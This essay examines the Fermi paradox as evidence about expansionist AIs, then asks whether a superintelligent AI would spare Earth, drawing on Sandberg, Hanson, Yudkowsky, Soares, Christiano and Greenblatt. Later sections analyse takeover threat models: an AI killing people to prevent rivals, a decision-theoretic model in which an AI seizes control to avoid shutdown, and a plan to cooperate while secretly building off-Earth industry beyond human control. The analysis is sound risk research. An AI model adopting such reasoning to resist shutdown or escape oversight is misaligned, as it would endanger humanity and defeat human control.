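In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) show how easily people underestimate the chance that N is zero. In their example, the chance of intelligent life at a star is the product of nine unknown factors, each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2. Setting every factor to its average of 0.1 gives a chance of one in a billion per star, or about 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, which makes an empty galaxy look almost impossible. Drawing the nine factors at random instead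 gives an empty galaxy more than 21% of the time, because a few very low factors are enough to make intelligent life extremely rare.

Using their own estimates of what science knows, Sandberg and colleagues put the chance that we are alone at 52% for the Milky Way and 38% for the observable universe. They count civilisations that would be detectable today, which only roughly matches N. But if N has at least a 38% chance of being zero, silence can favour modest AIs over expansionist ones by at most about 2.6 to 1.

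They also calculated which of their estimates the silence should change. Depending on the kind of search, the silence reduced their median estimate of how often life arises by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, but their estimate of a civilisation's typical lifetime by at most a factor of about two. Silence most affects the estimates we were least sure of, and we know very little about how life begins. If the uncertainty about the past steps covered less than seven powers of ten, the later steps, which include what AIs do, could explain more of the silence.

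Other estimates give a higher chance that we are not alone. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) treats humanity's existence as a data point and estimates a 97.6% chance that the observable universe contains more than one civilisation. But it doesn't rule out that we are alone in the Milky Way, and most of the observable universe is so far away that an AI there might not have had time to reach us.

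### When every AI stays home for the same reason

The formula also assumes that the AIs are independent. Sandberg and colleagues allow for a systematic cause that would make every search fail at once. If there is a probability s that something keeps all AIs at home, or hides them all, the chance of silence becomes

s + (1 − s)(1 − f)^N

For s = 10%, N = 100 and f = 5%, the probability of silence is about 10.5% instead of 0.6%. If we then observe silence, we should be about 95% confident that the shared cause was responsible.

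AIs from different planets wouldn't have learned from the same text, but they would face the same physics. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (2025) suggests that very advanced technology doesn't exist anywhere, and that the galaxy has only a modest number of civilisations. If so, the silence has nothing to do with what AIs want. (*Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) calls a universal ceiling on technology a contrived assumption.)

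AIs could also all decide against expansion for the same reason. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, discusses Sergey Popov's proposal that civilisations will leave their largest decisions to AIs, which will reject expansion if its main motives are prestige and romance. Ivliev answers that an AI could have better motives, such as storing backups of its civilisation's knowledge near other stars. Backups are worthwhile whenever the chance of a catastrophe at home, multiplied by the value of what it would destroy, exceeds the value of the resources the probes would use. It is hard to see why every AI in the galaxy would conclude that backups aren't worthwhile, unless the way civilisations build AIs reliably makes them indifferent to the distant future.

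### Nobody evolves in a region already taken

An expansionist AI that reached the young Earth would probably have used its matter, and nobody would have evolved here. Observers like us must therefore live where no such AI has arrived, however common they are elsewhere. This makes the lack of any sign of them nearby less informative than the formula implies.

A lot of expansion could be happening out of our sight. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) models self-spreading machines that start in random galaxies and travel outwards at a constant speed, with no new observers appearing in the places they reach. At a tenth of the speed of light, half the universe would be full by now if about one galaxy in a million had launched such machines. At nearly the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough. So if every galaxy had produced one AI-building civilisation by now,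 f could be as high as about one in a million at the slower speed and half the universe would still be empty.

What we should infer from living in an empty region depends on how we should reason from our own existence, which is disputed. Under the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were chosen at random from the observers who actually exist. All observers like us see empty surroundings, so Kipping finds that we can infer little from our existence alone about how full the universe is. Under the self-indication assumption, we reason as if we were chosen from all possible observers, which favours theories with more observers in our position.

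Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, worked out what the self-indication assumption implies for the chance that a civilisation at our stage goes on to expand. We should take the probability we gave to each possible value of that chance, divide it by the value, and rescale so that the total is 1. The same rule applies to each independent part of the chance, including f. If we began by thinking f equally likely to be 5% or 90%, the new odds in favour of 5% are

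(1 / 0.05) / (1 / 0.90) = 18

This shift is far larger than an empty sky could produce, and it comes with an equally large shift towards other reasons for not expanding, such as extinction before anyone builds a capable AI. Even a perfect survey that found no expanding civilisations would leave the estimate unchanged, because Olson and Ord are so uncertain how often civilisations arise that a lower rate would explain the result just as well.

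Few people should rely heavily on the 18 to 1 figure. Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, admits that the same approach might produce a "presumptuous philosopher", who is confident about how common civilisations are without having looked for them.

### An empty sky in a half-full universe

Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, built a model in which expansion is common and observers like us still see nothing. They began by asking why humans appeared so early. Many stars will outlive the Sun by trillions of years. If intelligent life requires n "hard steps", each of which would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable, the chance of completing them all grows with the nth power of the time available. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long is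 64 times as likely to produce intelligent life, so most intelligent life should appear around long-lived stars in the far future.

Their explanation is that "grabby" civilisations will soon fill the universe, and civilisations like ours can arise only before then. Grabby civilisations expand quickly, visibly change the regions they take, and keep them. Hanson and colleagues used Earth's history to estimate the number of hard steps, and the date at which we appeared to estimate how often grabby civilisations arise. They estimated that such civilisations already hold 40–50% of the universe and that our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

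On this account, we don't see them because they travel at more than half the speed of light. Suppose one started a billion light-years away, and ignore the expansion of the universe. Its first light would reach us after a billion years. At half the speed of light, its frontier would arrive a billion years after that light, but at 90% it would arrive only about 110 million years after. Few observers would live in the short interval between the arrival of the light and the arrival of the frontier.

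The model also covers civilisations that never expand. We should expect at least one other civilisation to have ever existed in the Milky Way only if more than 10,000 stay home for each one that expands. If 5% expanded, we should expect only about 0.002 others in the galaxy's whole past. N would then almost certainly be zero for the Milky Way, and we could learn nothing about f from the galaxy's silence.

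These numbers depend on the hard steps. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) challenges that model using the history of Earth's surface and life, and proposes that beings like humans were a more predictable result of evolution. If that is right, N could be larger, and the silence would be harder to explain.

### What would count as better evidence

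For now, the empty sky can shift the odds about first-built AIs by perhaps a factor of two or three, and probably less. We can't tell from it whether the silence is due to an AI's goals, its abilities, or the fate of its makers.

Searching more distant galaxies would help, since an AI could have taken a region there without yet having reached us. Sandberg and colleagues cite a survey of 100,000 galaxies that found none where a civilisation was using more than 85% of the starlight. Finding no cases among 100,000 means the true share is probably below 3 in 100,000, by the rule of three, which *Simulating the Stellar Bycatch* (2025) applies to radio transmitters. But *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) puts the typical distance to expanding civilisations at around a billion light-years, so surveys need to reach at least that far. Hanson and colleagues suggest looking for faint circular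 borders, in case the changes inside are subtle.

Such surveys would miss the small, low-power probes that Ivliev expects. *Undetected past contacts with technological species* (2026) makes the general point that finding nothing is evidence only against activity we could have detected. Ivliev recommends searching the Moon, asteroids and stable orbits for old artefacts. A dead probe on the Moon, with no sign of large-scale mining nearby, would suggest that an AI built elsewhere had used a few distant resources and left the rest.

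The most useful discovery would be a civilisation that had built a highly capable AI, could launch probes, and stayed at home. An AI with a 5% chance of being expansionist is 9.5 times as likely to stay home as one with a 90% chance, so we could learn more about f from a single case than from all the silence so far. A visible frontier of altered galaxies would show that somebody expands, but astronomers would still have to work out whether an AI had chosen to expand or was following its makers' orders.

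## Would an AI that can use distant resources leave Earth alone?

Space holds so much matter and energy that an AI able to reach it might seem not to need Earth. Effective accelerationists, who want people to develop AI as fast as possible, often give this as a reason not to fear superintelligence. If they are right, people might be safer with an AI that can use the whole solar system than with one that can't leave the planet.

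In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky replies that having plenty of something doesn't make anyone give part of it away. Suppose an AI surrounds the Sun with solar collectors. To keep Earth lit, it would have to leave a gap. Earth catches a disc of sunlight with the planet's own radius R, and at Earth's distance d the Sun's light has spread over a sphere of area 4πd², so the share that Earth catches is

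πR² / 4πd² = (6.37 × 10⁶ m)² / 4(1.5 × 10¹¹ m)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

The gap would reduce the energy the AI collects from the Sun by about one part in 2.2 billion. Over a billion years, the AI would lose about five months of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the French billionaire Bernard Arnault, who has $170 billion, for $77, which he could easily afford but won't send you.

Some readers disliked the comparison. One pointed out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, and another that people would only be asking to keep something they already have. But Yudkowsky claims only that a powerful mind won't give up even a small part of its wealth for a goal it doesn't share. He adds that if an AI did want to keep people alive, it wouldn't need a large solar system. Human bodies run on about 100 watts each, or 800 billion watts for everyone, which is roughly one part in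 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. So the size of space is little reason to think an AI would leave Earth alone unless it also cares about people.

People probably couldn't buy their sunlight from a superintelligence, because it could probably produce more with that sunlight than they could offer in exchange. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. If each country wants 30 of both, Freedonia must work 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia swaps 30 buns for 15 hot dogs, the totals fall to 25 and 45. But the example assumes that both countries go on existing, and it doesn't show that Freedonia gains more by trading with Sylvania than by taking its land.

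### Why Earth would come first

An AI could use both Earth's resources and distant ones. Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, argues that an indifferent AI would have reason to take energy from Earth's living things if it could get more than it used in extracting it, even though the Sun holds far more.

Earth is also where the AI would start, so its first mines, factories and launch sites would be here. Even an AI that wanted only a few other solar systems might therefore make Earth uninhabitable while trying to reach them. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point on If Anyone Builds It, where they describe humanity as being at "ground zero". In *Transcript: Yudkowsky on Bankless follow-up Q&A* (2023), a listener asked why an AI wouldn't just leave Earth and ignore us. Yudkowsky answered that it could colonise the universe slightly earlier if it first used up the energy within easy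 reach on Earth's surface.

Burning the biosphere would give an AI only a small head start. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of it gives about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. If that held for the whole planet, burning every living thing on Earth would release less energy than the Sun gives off in half a millisecond. An AI with working collectors around the Sun would have almost no use for this fuel, so the temptation to burn it is greatest at the start, before the collectors are working.

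Soares also gives a reason unrelated to fuel. People who have just built one superintelligence could build another that might be a real rival to the first. He thinks an indifferent AI would find it easier to take people apart than to watch them closely enough to stop them from building a rival.

### What sparing people would cost

In a comment on Soares's post, Christiano asked for numbers and guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Building industry as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, but he thought that keeping Earth livable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year. Ryan Greenblatt takes a similar view in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), where he expects that the delay would probably be less than a month and that AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources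 they could eventually reach.

An AI would lose very little by setting out a month late, because the universe changes slowly. If expansion carries one part in ten billion of the reachable galaxies out of range every year, a month's delay would lose the AI about one part in 120 billion.

Christiano thought industrial side effects were a much more important danger than the loss of sunlight. A simple calculation supports him. Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts from the Sun, and industry that gave off a tenth as much heat on the surface would warm the planet by about 6°C, before any feedbacks. That is roughly 600 times the power humanity uses now, but AI-run industry that started at today's power use and doubled every year would reach that level in a little over nine years, even if no one had decided to harm people.

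Carl Shulman, who agreed with nearly all of Christiano's comment, answered the worry about rivals by arguing that an AI could provide several superintelligent guards for every person. Even if guarding someone took a hundred times the power a human body uses, guarding everyone would take only about one five-trillionth of the Sun's output.

Christiano concluded that even a very slight preference for or against people would matter more to an AI than the resources it would gain by killing them. He thought Soares should have discussed whether AIs would have such preferences. Soares replied that he had meant to cover only truly indifferent AIs, and he added a sentence saying so to the top of his post. The two positions are compatible because an indifferent AI has a reason to take Earth, but one so weak that a little concern for people could outweigh it.

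AIs as a group would give up little by protecting people, but a single AI in a race could give up much more. If two rivals each double their industry every month, the one that pauses for a month to protect people will end up half the size of the other. Christiano considered conflict between AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. He also feared that a fairly weak AI might kill many people because it had no safer way to win. He put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50%.

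### Independence without a fight

An AI that people can still switch off has another reason to attack them. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI that earns a reward r at each time step. If it cooperates, people shut it down with probability p at every step, and after that it earns nothing. It can instead seize control, which costs it C once but ends the danger for good. As in Turner and colleagues' model, γ is the discount factor, which is higher for a more patient AI. The two choices are worth

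cooperating: r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

fighting: −C + γr / (1 − γ)

With r set to 1, fighting pays if C is less than

γ / (1 − γ) − 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p))

For γ = 0.99 and p = 1%, this comes to 99 − 50.25 = 48.75, so the AI would give up almost 49 steps' worth of reward to be safe from shutdown. A less patient AI with γ = 0.9, facing a 10% risk at every step, would give up about 3.7. With γ = 0.5 and a 50% risk, the AI wouldn't fight even if fighting carried no penalty.

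Saklakov then adds a human player who can work all this out. If the AI would lose nothing by fighting, people have a reason to shut it down first, so peace isn't stable. Both sides can leave each other alone if the AI would lose by fighting.

Saklakov also claims that almost all goals would lead an AI without built-in concern for people to seize control. This goes well beyond the theorems by Turner and colleagues that he bases it on, and his own formula shows that the AI would not attack if the downsides were large enough. He also assumes that an attack always succeeds. If a failed attack meant immediate shutdown, the patient AI in the first example would need a chance of success above 51% for attacking to be worthwhile, even if attacking had no other downside.

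In *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, Potapov (2026) argues that such models leave out a third choice. An AI could cooperate while it still depends on Earth's factories, and use that time to build industry elsewhere that people can't switch off. Potapov's example is Mars, which has carbon, hydrogen, oxygen, metals and possibly nuclear fuel. He thinks advanced AI might make such a project feasible within decades or a century.

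Potapov relates this plan to each part of Saklakov's formula. The shutdown risk p would fall as the AI became less dependent on Earth. The cost C would be high at first, because a war would cut off precision parts that the AI couldn't yet make. Cooperation would keep r high by giving the AI access to human industry. A patient AI, with γ close to 1, would have the most to lose from a war that ended the project early.

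Potapov gives no equations for this, though he mentions that someone could add a variable for how independent the AI has become. A simple version keeps Saklakov's formula but ends the shutdown risk after a fixed number of steps, when the AI becomes independent. The table uses γ = 0.99.

| Risk of shutdown per step | How long the risk lasts | Fighting pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | forever | 48.8 |
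| 1% | 100 steps | 42.1 |
| 1% | 20 steps | 15.5 |
| 5% | 20 steps | 57.8 |
| none | – | never pays |

A quick route to independence makes fighting much less attractive to an AI, as Potapov expects. But people may not want an AI to escape their control. If its space programme makes them five times as likely to shut it down, the AI has more reason to fight than if it had no route to independence. Potapov acknowledges that people might be unable to credibly promise continued cooperation, and that the AI might be unable to prove its intentions to them.

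His argument also covers only one motive, survival. In Saklakov's model, the AI earns the same reward per step before and after it takes over, so it fights to survive and gains nothing from Earth's matter or sunlight. An AI with a secure base on Mars would no longer need to guard against being shut down, but if it was expansionist and indifferent to people, it could still surround the Sun with solar collectors. Potapov says independence wouldn't make an AI benevolent, and that how it treated people afterwards would depend on its goals.

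### Would it care a little?

A random AI would almost certainly give people no special weight. If its goal gives every arrangement of matter a separate random score, only a tiny share of the arrangements include living people, so the highest-scoring one almost certainly contains nobody. If the rule for drawing goals instead favours simple ones, a goal that mentioned humans would be less likely than the same goal without them, by a factor of about 10³⁰ if describing humans took 100 extra bits. A short goal such as "change as little as possible" might protect people without mentioning them. But a random draw is just as likely to give people negative weight as positive weight, unless the rule favours one over the other.

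A first-built AI learns from human-written text, mostly about people, and its trainers reward it for being useful to them. Christiano thinks there are many ways such a system could come to care slightly about the civilisation that made it. He notes that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would willingly spend far more on protecting the environment, helping aliens or respecting gods they don't believe in.

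In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guesses that AIs that had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive about 85% of the time. The motive could come from the AI's own values or from a deal with others who cared, such as aliens. He gives around a 70% chance that such a motive exists and is enough to prevent mass death from industrial expansion. After adding deaths from the takeover itself and from AIs that actively want to harm people, he expects about half of humanity to die, with a 25% chance of extinction. The desire to harm people is a greater concern with first-built AIs than with random ones, because their training is full of humans and could leave them with strange preferences about us.

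One reader of Greenblatt's notes thought the chance of even slight care was no more than 10–15%, with only 1% coming from training. In the reader's example of slight care, the AI loses 1 unit of utility for each person it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it uses. It would lose 8 billion units by killing all eight billion people, so it wouldn't kill them just to get all of the Sun's output. The reader thought it would also slow its expansion to keep them alive.

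But that depends on how much the AI would lose in total by delaying. Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes could reach about 4 billion galaxies. If each has 100 billion stars, one part in 120 billion of them is more than 3 billion stars. This AI values that many stars over 400 times as much as everyone alive, so it would wait less than two hours for us. Slight care protects people much more reliably if the AI sets aside a fixed share of its resources for them, or if it values each extra star less than the last. If its values followed the logarithmic curve that fitted many of the language models' answers, losing a billionth of its stars would matter equally little to it however many it had.

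Yudkowsky doubts that developers could instil even a little care of the right kind. In the session with Bankless listeners, he agreed that a tiny amount would be enough to save us, but said that getting it into an AI is basically the same problem as getting the AI to care completely. He compared it to asking for a computer that usually runs DOS, an early, very simple operating system, but runs Windows 11 a tiny fraction of the time. Somebody would still have to write all of Windows 11 to make that computer work.

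The comparison fits an AI whose values developers have to write from scratch. A language model already contains a great deal of information about what people want, so in a sense much of Windows is already on the disk. Yudkowsky calls this "a distant glimmer of hope", but he objects that human morality isn't clearly labelled within that information, so trainers can't simply pick it out and make it the model's goal.

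A better answer is that an AI needs to share much less of human values to let people live than to create a good future. It needs only a reluctance to kill people or destroy what they depend on. One commenter on Soares's post suggested that AIs with messy values, loosely based on human culture, might respect the boundaries of other beings. Such AIs wouldn't want to create humans if there were none, but they would leave existing humans alone.

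In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares describe how an AI that cared slightly about people could still harm them. People who love nature might remove its parasites if they could, and an AI that liked people might edit them in the same way. It might grant every wish, including someone's wish for humanity's destruction. Or it might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, tiny worms that outnumber every other kind of animal. Most of these disasters happen because the AI tries to do something for people, so a habit of leaving people alone would avoid many of them. But the habit would have to cover side effects, since an AI can also kill everyone by blocking the Sun or overheating the planet.

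Christiano also points out that many humans are at least slightly kind to weaker creatures, even though evolution wasn't directed at that result. Yudkowsky thinks this kindness came from particular details of human history and won't appear in AIs by itself. One example is too few to tell how many other histories would have had the same result. Still, the developers of a first-built AI are at least trying to make it considerate. If the goal is only human survival, that makes the problem look easier than writing all of Windows. Yudkowsky and Soares would still consider it a tragedy if people survived in a small enclosure while an AI used everything else.

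### AIs that want nothing beyond Earth

An AI with no use for other stars isn't necessarily safer to live with. Saklakov's AI would fight just to keep earning the same reward. Similarly, an AI that only wanted to keep one lamp lit could attack people if they were likely to turn the AI off or build a rival.

Such an AI could even have to give up a larger share of its resources to spare people. For an AI with access to whole galaxies, everything people need is a vanishingly small share of what it has. But farming takes up about a third of Earth's land, so an AI that wanted only to cover Earth's land with computers would have to give up a third of it to leave the farms alone. Being willing to give up a millionth of its resources for people would be enough for the first AI to spare them, but far too little for the second.

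Impatience has a similar effect. An AI that discounts the future by 10% a year has little reason to send probes to Andromeda, but a month's delay would reduce the value of everything it was waiting for by about 0.8%. That is roughly a billion times the share a patient AI would lose, so the impatient one would need to care far more about people to wait for them to reach safety. Greenblatt notes that impatient AIs would also have less reason to take over and would be more willing to accept a deal. People would have to offer the deal early, while they still had something the AI wanted immediately, such as electricity or computers.
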